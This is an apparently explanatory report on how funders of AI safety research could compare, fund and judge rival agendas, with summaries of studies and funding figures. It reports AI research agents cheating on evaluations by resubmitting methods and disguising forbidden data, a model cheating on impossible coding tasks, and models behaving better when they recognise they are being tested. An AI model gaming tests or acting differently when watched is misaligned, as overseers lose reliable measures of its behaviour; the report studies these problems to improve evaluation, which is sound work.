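A commenter in Marks's thread also objected that a probe learns harmful intent as the data's labellers understood it, while the model may use a slightly different concept. An autoencoder that found the model's concept would then score lower for doing so. The commenter suggested testing whether each method can predict what the model will do, such as refuse a request. That test would be fairer if the funder wants to understand models, but the original test, which the linear probe won, was the right one if the funder wants to catch dangerous requests.

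In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies and found that the usefulness of sparse autoencoders depends on the task and on what researchers compare them with. In a test of controlling which language a model answers in, a simple direction in the activations scored 84.5 and the autoencoder version scored 42.3. The two methods worked on different layers of the model, which may explain part of the gap.

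*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a more basic weakness in the measures. The researchers set important parts of autoencoders to random values, froze them, and compared these autoencoders with fully trained ones. One variant, called soft-frozen, reconstructed activations as well as a standard trained autoencoder and only 6 percent worse than the fully trained version of the same design. A good reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the concepts a model uses.

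Lamsiyah and colleagues separate four claims about a sparse autoencoder: that it recovers a known structure, that people can understand its features, that the model uses them, and that they help with a task. Evidence for one claim may be no evidence for another. For example, changing a feature may change the model's answer through a route the model doesn't normally use. The feature is then useful for controlling the model but doesn't explain how the model normally produces its answer. A funder should decide which claim it is paying to establish before it chooses a test.

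The DeepMind team dropped a method but stayed in interpretability, planning to compare models before and after training and to study models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive. CMU's speech researchers similarly stayed in their field when they moved from ANGEL to Sphinx. DeepMind's decision also deserves some weight because the team had put a lot of work into the method. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, experts' harsh scores in their own field proved more reliable than their generous ones.

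### Automated researchers on ten known failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) may be the nearest thing AI safety has to a common task. It covered ten failures that existing tests can measure, including deception, jailbreaks, sycophancy and power seeking. Five copies of an AI agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model for about 30 minutes, saw the score, and started again.

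Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's performance and a perfect score each method closed on three to five benchmarks. They combined the results using the geometric mean, which gives uneven results a lower score than an ordinary average does. A method that closed 80, 50 and 10 percent of the gap on three benchmarks would score 34 percent, compared with 47 percent under an ordinary average. A method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero. The researchers rejected methods that significantly harmed the model's general abilities, and hid one further benchmark from the agents.

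The agents' top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in almost all of the open-ended conversations in which another AI system tried to provoke bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety wrote 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. At about $4 an hour for each agent, a team of five costs roughly $130 for that time, excluding training costs, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of a researcher's time.

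Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. If every idea were equally good and only noise separated the scores, the best of 150 would score about 2.6 standard deviations above average, and the best of four about one. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that preserved the model's general abilities scored above zero, so the human ideas were easy to beat. The hidden benchmark and the conversations are better evidence, because the agents could not tune their methods to them.

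Chen and colleagues also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Most of these agents resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance, and others disguised forbidden data. None of the reported methods came from cheating. The rate may be much higher on other work. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45 percent of the time.

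A funder could reasonably conclude that automated search is a cheap way to find training methods for failures that already have good tests. The funder might then pay fewer people to invent such methods and more to build the tests. In the study, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, which further supports this. But both groups began by reading the same human research, so the result doesn't show that human ideas are unnecessary.

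Only training methods could enter the study, so its results are not evidence that training is a better agenda than interpretability, scalable oversight or theory. The study also shows how hard it would be to divide credit between agendas. The agents' methods for resisting jailbreaks combined safety training with editing a direction inside the model that earlier research had linked to refusing requests. A funder who counted those methods as successes for training would give no credit to the research on model internals that made them possible.

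Relying on such agents could also narrow the field. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that already dominated the literature. When Chen and colleagues accepted only unusual methods, the winning method did much better in the open-ended conversations on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. A funder could ask for some unusual methods as a hedge, without expecting them to be better on average.

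The study gives little evidence on whether results from current models carry over to far more capable systems. Most of the models had between 2 and 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The improved version scored 65 percent on the behavioural test, close to the released version's 72 percent, after training on only about 2,400 examples. But Opus 4.8 is only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5, scoring 158 against 156 on a general capability index. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the gains would last through a lot of further training on other tasks, and they warn that the results may not extend to research without clear tests.

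### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave better when it recognises that someone is testing it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of ordinary conversations but only 1 percent of the conversations it recognises as tests. If it recognises half of the tests, researchers will measure misbehaviour in 5.5 percent of all tests. Now suppose a training method raises the recognition rate to 90 percent and changes nothing else. Measured misbehaviour falls to 1.9 percent, and the method appears to have removed about two-thirds of the problem, although the model still misbehaves in 10 percent of ordinary conversations.

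If models behave better when they recognise a test, comparisons between research agendas could be distorted. Training on many test-like examples may teach a model to recognise tests, so training methods can appear more effective than they are. A better tool for inspecting a model's activations would not benefit in this way, and might look worse because there would be less misbehaviour for it to detect.

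Automated research may make the problem worse. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI researcher giving a file a name like "scheming_test.py", which would show the model that it is being tested for scheming. A human reviewer might catch that, but models can also recognise who wrote a text from clues that people would not think to check.

In their trials on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model more likely to suspect a test. This keeps researchers from mistaking a rise in test recognition for progress, but the model may still recognise tests as often as it did before training. They propose research on tests that are harder for models to recognise. Until those exist, a funder should ask for the recognition rate before and after training alongside every behavioural score. The reported rate may be too low, because researchers who count only the cases in which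 a model writes that it suspects a test will miss those in which it suspects one without writing so.

### Agendas without a shared score

Scalable oversight, theory and the more ambitious kinds of interpretability have no score that can be fairly compared with the training methods' results, but their supporters can still name results that would count as progress.

Scalable oversight is hard to measure because its real test requires work that people cannot judge, so nobody knows the right answer. AISI suggests substitute tests. Researchers can hide some of an AI system's actions from the judge, to imitate the limits of human understanding, and then check the judge's verdict against the full record. They can also collect questions on which a dishonest debater wins with an argument so tangled that an honest opponent cannot efficiently point out the mistake. A form of debate that solved such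 cases would pass a test that its critics take seriously. AISI also wants realistic problems on which larger models do no better, or do worse, so that general progress in AI cannot account for an improvement.

Even if existing oversight methods, including debate, succeeded on single questions, Bowkis and colleagues think they would lack a good way to combine many pieces of evidence that share the same assumptions. A developer has to combine such evidence when it decides whether a system is safe to release.

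Interpretability researchers who want a complete account of a model have no list of its true concepts to check their answers against. They can build artificial data from known features and see how many a method recovers, but the results can depend heavily on the settings. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe one such experiment, in which a common type of autoencoder recovered 98.4 percent of the features when it could use 20 at a time and 23.4 percent when it could use 50. For a real model, nobody knows the right number in advance.

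Marks proposes the more practical target of finding and removing an unwanted process inside a model when the available data cannot separate the behaviour people want from behaviour that only looks like it. For example, a model that gives the answer it believes and one that gives the answer its user believes will look the same whenever the two beliefs agree. Few other methods can remove the unwanted process without new data. His team tried the approach on a classifier that relied on people's gender, but deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too. He took this to mean the task was too easy, and still thinks the approach could work on harder ones.

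Theory is easier to check in one respect, because experts can usually agree on whether a proof is correct, though they find it much harder to agree on whether its assumptions will hold for a real AI system. Where possible, the funder can ask theorists for predictions that would test those assumptions. A theorist who designs a new form of debate, as Jonah Brown-Cohen and Geoffrey Irving did in a 2025 paper that Arb Research lists, could predict how it will do on the tangled arguments that AISI wants to collect. An experimenter could then run the test, and a failed prediction would show that at least one assumption was wrong.

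Some theoretical research will not produce predictions about any existing system. Mild optimisation, for example, is meant for systems powerful enough to do great damage by pursuing a slightly wrong goal, and weak systems may never be able to do such damage. A funder who thinks this work is worthwhile should give it a fixed share of the budget and ask other theorists to judge it. If it were scored on the same measure as training methods, it would get zero for reasons unrelated to its merit.

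## Who funds and who judges AI safety research

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy, appears to supply most of the outside funding for AI safety research. The other main sources are the OpenAI Foundation, a fund run by the UK's AISI, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the AI companies themselves.

### How much each funder gives

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

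Its grantmakers mostly judge people and plans. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got an initial $10 million for a new institute 12 days after the first conversation. In 2025, Open Philanthropy invited proposals in 21 research areas, starred its favourites, and warned applicants that it would set a high bar for certain others. It ranked these areas by its own opinion of them, much as a funder does when setting first shares.

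Past work influences renewals. Coefficient Giving praises the record of Redwood Research, which pioneered work on AI control, and its grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. They also recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI. But its announcement of the grants gives no measure that either organisation must meet to get more funding.

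The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, has far more money but has only begun to spend it. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting the New York Times, reports that the foundation gave about $41 million to all causes in 2025. In spring 2026, Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", a programme that covers biological threats, cybersecurity, young people and the safety of AI models. A Chinese news brief, TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, reports that by December the foundation had approved $1 billion across all its programmes in eight months and paid out several hundred million. It is unclear how much went to model safety. In August, the foundation was still looking for a founding grantmaker in that area (OpenAI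 Foundation's *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*), and it does not appear to have said what grantees must achieve to get more money.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) awarded the first grants from its fund, the Alignment Project, in February 2026. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the total at £27 million for 60 projects, chosen from more than 800 applications. AISI assessed the applications for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team ability. These criteria all concern what a project might do, since none had results yet.

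In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology promised a second round that summer, but it does not seem to have happened. By August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) said in *The Alignment Project* that applications were closed and that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. The 60 teams therefore have no known second round in which good results could earn them more funding.

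The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends grants on behalf of Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian technology investor. It recommended $34.33 million in 2025, some of it for biosecurity and other causes. For 2026, the fund planned $14–28 million for its main round and another $6–12 million for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement.

A lot of AI safety research takes place inside AI companies, which do not publish comparable budgets for it. Arb Research counted about 500 people working in iterative alignment. At $500,000 each, they would cost $250 million a year, excluding computing. The companies also pay outsiders through fellowships, residencies and academic grants, which Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) describes as a growing ecosystem. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, manages an AI Safety Fund that gave more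 than $5 million to 11 grantees in its latest round, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

| Funder | Recent amounts | What later money depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million in 2025, and over $1 billion expected in 2026 | Grantmakers' judgement, including of past work |
| OpenAI Foundation | Over $130 million for AI resilience, in preparation in spring 2026 | No published rule |
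| Alignment Project | £27 million in February 2026 | No second round so far |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34.33 million in 2025 | A new application to new judges |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $5 million in December 2025 | Whether a project suits the fund's narrow priorities |
| AI companies' own research | Unknown | Internal decisions |

None of these funders appears to have published a rule for basing later funding on measured results. The closest example is Google DeepMind's decision to cut back its work on sparse autoencoders after they performed worse than a simple classifier, but that was one team changing its own plans.

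### What Resolution has to do for its last $52 million

Part of Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is conditional. The recipient, Resolution, is a nonprofit that began in June 2026 under Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, to work on alignment theory and related experiments with a lot of help from AI. Resolution announced the grant in July (Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026)). Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* confirms that the grant is $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on "a combination of hiring success and compute needs".

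Neither condition depends on what the research finds, so Resolution could hire well, use a lot of computing and receive the full amount without making progress on alignment. The conditions do protect Coefficient Giving from paying for staff and computing that Resolution cannot use, which is a real risk with an organisation only a few weeks old.

A condition on results would be harder to write. Resolution aims either to make progress or to find evidence of why alignment is hard, so a bonus for progress alone would discourage it from reporting obstacles. Coefficient Giving could instead have made, say, $10 million conditional on Resolution producing claims that outsiders could check, such as a proof or a test of a new form of debate. It would have paid the same amount whether the claims supported Resolution's approach or counted against it.

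Resolution may be well placed to accept such a condition, because it argues that theory offers more ways to check an answer than experiments that only raise a metric. Coefficient Giving is its only funder for now, so no other funder yet has reason to ask what would count as success. Resolution hopes to raise money from others once it has demonstrated success, and they will then have to decide what counts.

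### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund divides money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has the most explicit procedure for judges who disagree. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes how twelve "recommenders" assessed the applications. Each stated a marginal utility function for every applicant, meaning how much good each further dollar would do as the applicant's total grew. They discussed the applications and could revise their functions. Tallinn stated a similar function for each recommender, based on how much he valued giving them more money to direct. Software then simulated many ways of delegating the budget, and Tallinn could adjust the final amounts.

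In a simplified example, two judges have 100 units to divide between programmes A and B. Each judge puts a value on the first unit in each programme, and each further unit is worth 0.1 less than the one before.

| | First unit in A | First unit in B | Split this judge would choose alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 10 | 3 | 85 to 15 |
| Judge 2 | 6 | 8 | 40 to 60 |

The funder could average the judges' values. The first unit is then worth 8 in A and 5.5 in B, and the marginal values are equal when A gets 62.5 units and B gets 37.5.

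Or the funder could give each judge 50 units and let them take turns spending one unit at a time. Judge 1 always chooses A. Judge 2 would have given A 40 units if she controlled the whole budget, but she can see that Judge 1 is already paying for A, so she spends everything on B. A and B each get 50 units. Averaging gives Judge 1's strong preference more weight than Judge 2's mild one, whereas taking turns counts only which option each judge prefers.

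Averaging also rewards exaggeration. If Judge 1 claimed that A's first unit was worth 14, A would get 72.5 units. When the judges have their own budgets, the same exaggeration does not change the allocation.

Separate budgets also help a programme that has only one supporter. Suppose Judge 2 values the first unit in a third programme, C, at 3.4, and Judge 1 thinks C is worthless. The average is 1.7, less than the 1.75 that the last unit is worth in A or B, so C gets nothing. But if Judge 2 has her own 50 units, the last one she puts into B is worth only 3 to her, so she will move some money to C.

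The funder can also trust one judge more than the other. If it assigns a value of 8 to the first unit Judge 1 directs and 6 to the first unit Judge 2 directs, and each judge's next unit is again worth 0.1 less than the last, Judge 1 gets 60 units to spend and Judge 2 gets 40. The programmes then also get 60 and 40.

The fund divided its recommenders into three groups, Main, Freedom and Fairness. It also added a simulated recommender that used the average of everyone's functions, scaled to give each person equal influence. The Freedom group recommended $1,002,000 for PIBBSS, which runs research on intelligent behaviour, while the Main group recommended $12,000. The research organisation FAR.AI got $676,000 of its $919,000 from the simulated recommender, which suggests broad support rather than enthusiasm from one group.

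The figures do not always directly reflect the judges' opinions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) got $1,561,000 from the Freedom group and $46,000 from the Main group. But two of the six Main recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, run MIRI, so a conflict of interest may explain part of the gap.

Tallinn's choice of whom to trust probably mattered a great deal. The fund had expected the Freedom and Fairness groups, which had three recommenders each, to direct $2–4 million per group, but the Freedom group directed $13.99 million and the Fairness group $1.8 million.

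The procedure doesn't measure outcomes. Applicants must reapply each time, and past funding doesn't guarantee more. The recommenders change from round to round, so an agenda that one group dislikes may do better with the next. But new recommenders have no particular reason to check whether their predecessors were right about what the extra money would do.

### The same people on several sides

Coefficient Giving's expected $1 billion is more than nine-tenths of the combined total for Coefficient Giving, the Alignment Project's grants and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, using the upper estimate for that round. This total excludes the OpenAI Foundation and the companies' own research. Even so, if a few grantmakers at Coefficient Giving misjudge an agenda and underfund it, the smaller funders cannot cover the shortfall.

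When several funders support the same grantee, they may not have judged its work independently. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among FAR.AI's principal supporters. Schmidt Sciences also backs the Alignment Project. If one funder gives partly because another already has, the second grant adds little evidence that the work is good.

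Some evaluators also help design the work they evaluate. Coefficient Giving is proud that its grantmakers have encouraged some grantees to bring it bigger plans. AISI helped shortlisted applicants improve their plans and offers support throughout a project. This probably makes the projects better. But a grantmaker who suggested an expansion may be slow to conclude that it failed, so someone else should review it.

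AI companies pay for research that may judge their own products. The AI Safety Fund's purposes include standardised outside evaluations of the most advanced models (Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*), and one of its grants went to Apollo Research for tools that detect scheming by AI agents. OpenAI gave the Alignment Project £5.6 million ($7.5 million) and said its money would not influence which projects AISI chose (Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*). That is a useful safeguard for one funding round, but a fund that hopes for another contribution still has a reason to avoid displeasing its donor.

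The OpenAI Foundation has a bigger conflict of interest. It plans to pay for independent tests through its model safety programme, but almost all of its $167 billion consists of OpenAI shares or rights to them. If a damaging finding lowered OpenAI's value by 10 percent, the foundation would lose about $17 billion, more than 100 times the value of the AI resilience grants it was finalising in spring. The foundation may still want to hear bad news early, since an accident could cost it more, but testers who depend on it to renew their funding cannot be sure that it does.

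Even charities with no stake in OpenAI may come to depend on the industry's success. Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if OpenAI and Anthropic list their shares. Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that money for scrutinising AI companies would then rise and fall with their valuations. By October, the AI companies and their owners had promised nearly $300 billion to philanthropy, but had published no detailed plans for most of it (La Nación, *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna*, 2026).

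People also move between these roles. Jacob Trefethen left Coefficient Giving for the OpenAI Foundation in 2026, although he works on health rather than AI safety (Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026)). Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September. According to Cadena 3's *OpenAI incorpora a un destacado investigador crítico de la IA*, he will continue to advise the US government body that evaluates AI models but stay out of matters involving OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that the world should judge all AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

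The Alignment Project has similar overlaps. Its advisory board includes Yoshua Bengio, whose organisation LawZero received one of the 60 grants, and Zico Kolter, who leads OpenAI's safety committee (Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*). A separate panel of reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals, so these overlaps are not evidence of favouritism. In such a small field, a funder that excluded everyone with a connection might have no experts left, but it can instead publish who recused themselves from each decision.

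### AI models as graders

Grading every rival method with the same AI model makes the scores comparable but exposes them all to that model's mistakes. As with human judges, adding more models helps little if they make the same mistakes, and they often do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim, Garg and colleagues, examined more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If each model had picked at random from three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

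*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel, Strüber and colleagues, found that AI judges give higher scores to models that make mistakes similar to their own. It also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, so a funder has little reason to expect this bias to disappear. The exact figures may no longer hold, because newer systems have since overtaken the models tested.

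Suppose three AI graders each miss 20 percent of the flaws in a set of safety methods, and half of each grader's misses are flaws that none of the three can detect. Together, they will then miss about 10 percent of the flaws, compared with 0.8 percent if their misses were independent.

A grader's preference for models like itself could also favour one agenda. A training method that uses examples written by the grader's own model family may produce a model that the grader scores too highly, while a tool for inspecting activations would get no such advantage. The funder should use graders from a different family where it can. It should also pay people to check a random sample of the grades, including cases where all the graders agree, because checking only the disagreements would miss mistakes that all the graders make.

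### Proposals for paying by results

A prize lets unknown researchers compete with established organisations. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ways to get an AI system to report the information it holds. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. Nobody solved the problem, so the judges had to decide which partial ideas deserved money.

Competitors also have to fund their own work until they win. A 5 percent chance of winning $1 million has an expected value of only $50,000, which would not pay for one researcher for a year at most AI safety organisations.

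In a builder and breaker tournament, one group proposes safety methods and another tries to defeat them. A successful attack is clear evidence of a flaw, even if the two groups hold different theories. Surviving the attacks is weaker evidence that a method is safe. If three independent teams each have a 40 percent chance of finding a flaw, a flawed method still has a 22 percent chance of surviving all three. If the teams all search with the same AI model and overlook the same things, the flawed method's chance of surviving could be close to 60 percent. Today's attackers, whether human or AI, may also be much weaker than the systems that eventually matter.

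If funders pay after seeing results, they don't have to predict which work will succeed, but researchers must still cover their own costs in the meantime. This can also reward recklessness, because the lowest possible payment is zero, even for harmful work. Suppose a project is equally likely to do $10 million of good or $20 million of harm. A funder that pays the full value of good results would pay $5 million on average, although the project does $5 million of net harm on average. To avoid rewarding such projects, the funder would have to judge whether the project was a reasonable risk when it began, as well as how it turned out.

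The Survival and Flourishing Fund attaches a different condition to some of its money by pledging to match what other donors give, up to a limit. These pledges made up about $9.7 million of the $34.33 million it recommended in 2025. They encourage grantees to find more than one supporter, but the matching money depends on persuading other donors rather than on successful research.

A written rubric with a scale for each criterion makes reviewers consider the same questions and lets the funder compare their scores with later results. But the choice of criteria can favour one side before any project is reviewed. "Actionability", one of the Alignment Project's criteria, suits practical tools but may count against theory about systems that do not exist yet. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* limits support for technical work to projects that might apply to strongly superintelligent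 systems. That criterion favours theory, and no score on a current model can show whether a project meets it. A funder of rival agendas should let each camp write some of the criteria, and should keep the scores separate instead of adding them up.

Better monitoring of past grants is the easiest of these proposals to adopt, and it doesn't require research projects to compete on a common score. Before making a grant, the grantmaker writes down what the grantee should achieve and how likely that is. A few years later, someone else checks whether the grantee achieved it. If a grantmaker gave 100 projects a 70 percent chance each and only 45 succeeded, the funder would know to discount that grantmaker's optimism.

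Coefficient Giving could pay outsiders to check the results of its grants, so that checking doesn't take staff away from new ones. It names staff time as the main limit on its work. One percent of $1 billion is $10 million, enough for 200 reviews a year at $50,000 each. A harder problem is that grantees may become less candid if every setback goes on their record, so reviewers should ask what the grantee learned as well as whether it met its target.

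### A scheme a funder could start now

A funder with $100 million a year could divide it as follows. The amounts are only a reasonable starting point.

| Part of the budget | Amount | How the funder allocates it |
|---|---|---|
| Floor for agendas without a fair score | $45 million | Judges' stated marginal values, with shares fixed for three years |
| Contested share | $30 million | Results of a common test, with limited transfers |
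| Outside test bodies and graders | $15 million | Long contracts that do not depend on the findings |
| Randomised slice | $10 million | Lotteries within each agenda |

The floor would support theory, much of scalable oversight and the more ambitious interpretability research. The funder could choose equal numbers of judges from each camp and some from outside. It could also use the Survival and Flourishing Fund's method with a separate budget for each judge, so that an unpopular agenda would need the support of only one judge. Grantees would name results that would count as progress, and researchers from rival camps would estimate how likely those results are if the approach is wrong. An agenda that missed its results would keep its full funding for the three years, but the funder would consider the miss in its next decision.

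The funder would give the contested share of the funding to agendas it can compare with the same test. Suppose training methods, AI control and tools that inspect a model's activations each start with $10 million. Every team protects the same model with the same computing budget, and independent attackers try to make it do harm. The score is the share of attacks that succeed. The funder excludes any method that makes the model much less useful, and checks whether each method has made the model better at recognising tests.

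The funder would move at most $3 million a round from the worst-scoring agenda to the best-scoring one, and only if the gap was statistically significant and also appeared on a hidden set of attacks. No agenda would fall below $5 million while the contest lasted. The best scorer would also have to show what it could do with the extra money. If two methods worked better together than either did alone, the funder should leave their shares unchanged, because closing one would weaken both.

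The test bodies would run the contest, pay the attackers and check the AI graders. They should not enter their own methods or take money from the companies whose models they test. A five-year contract would make it easier for them to publish results that the funder dislikes. They would need access to the companies' models, and a company could refuse, so the funder should get written agreement before the first round. Until it does, the test bodies could use open models.

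The last $10 million would go to proposals that the judges consider neither clearly good nor clearly bad. At about $600,000 each, it would pay for 16 projects. The funder would choose the winners by lottery within each agenda, follow an equal number of losers, and have judges assess the work of both groups without knowing who won. With 16 projects in each group, the funder could reliably detect only a very large effect, about one standard deviation. After four years, it could detect an effect half that size.

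A funder with $10 million a year should not run the whole scheme. A contested share of $3 million would support few teams, and Coefficient Giving's grants would outweigh any transfer between them. The funder could instead pay for a test body independent of the larger funders, or support promising work in the areas that Open Philanthropy listed in 2025 as least likely to get money.
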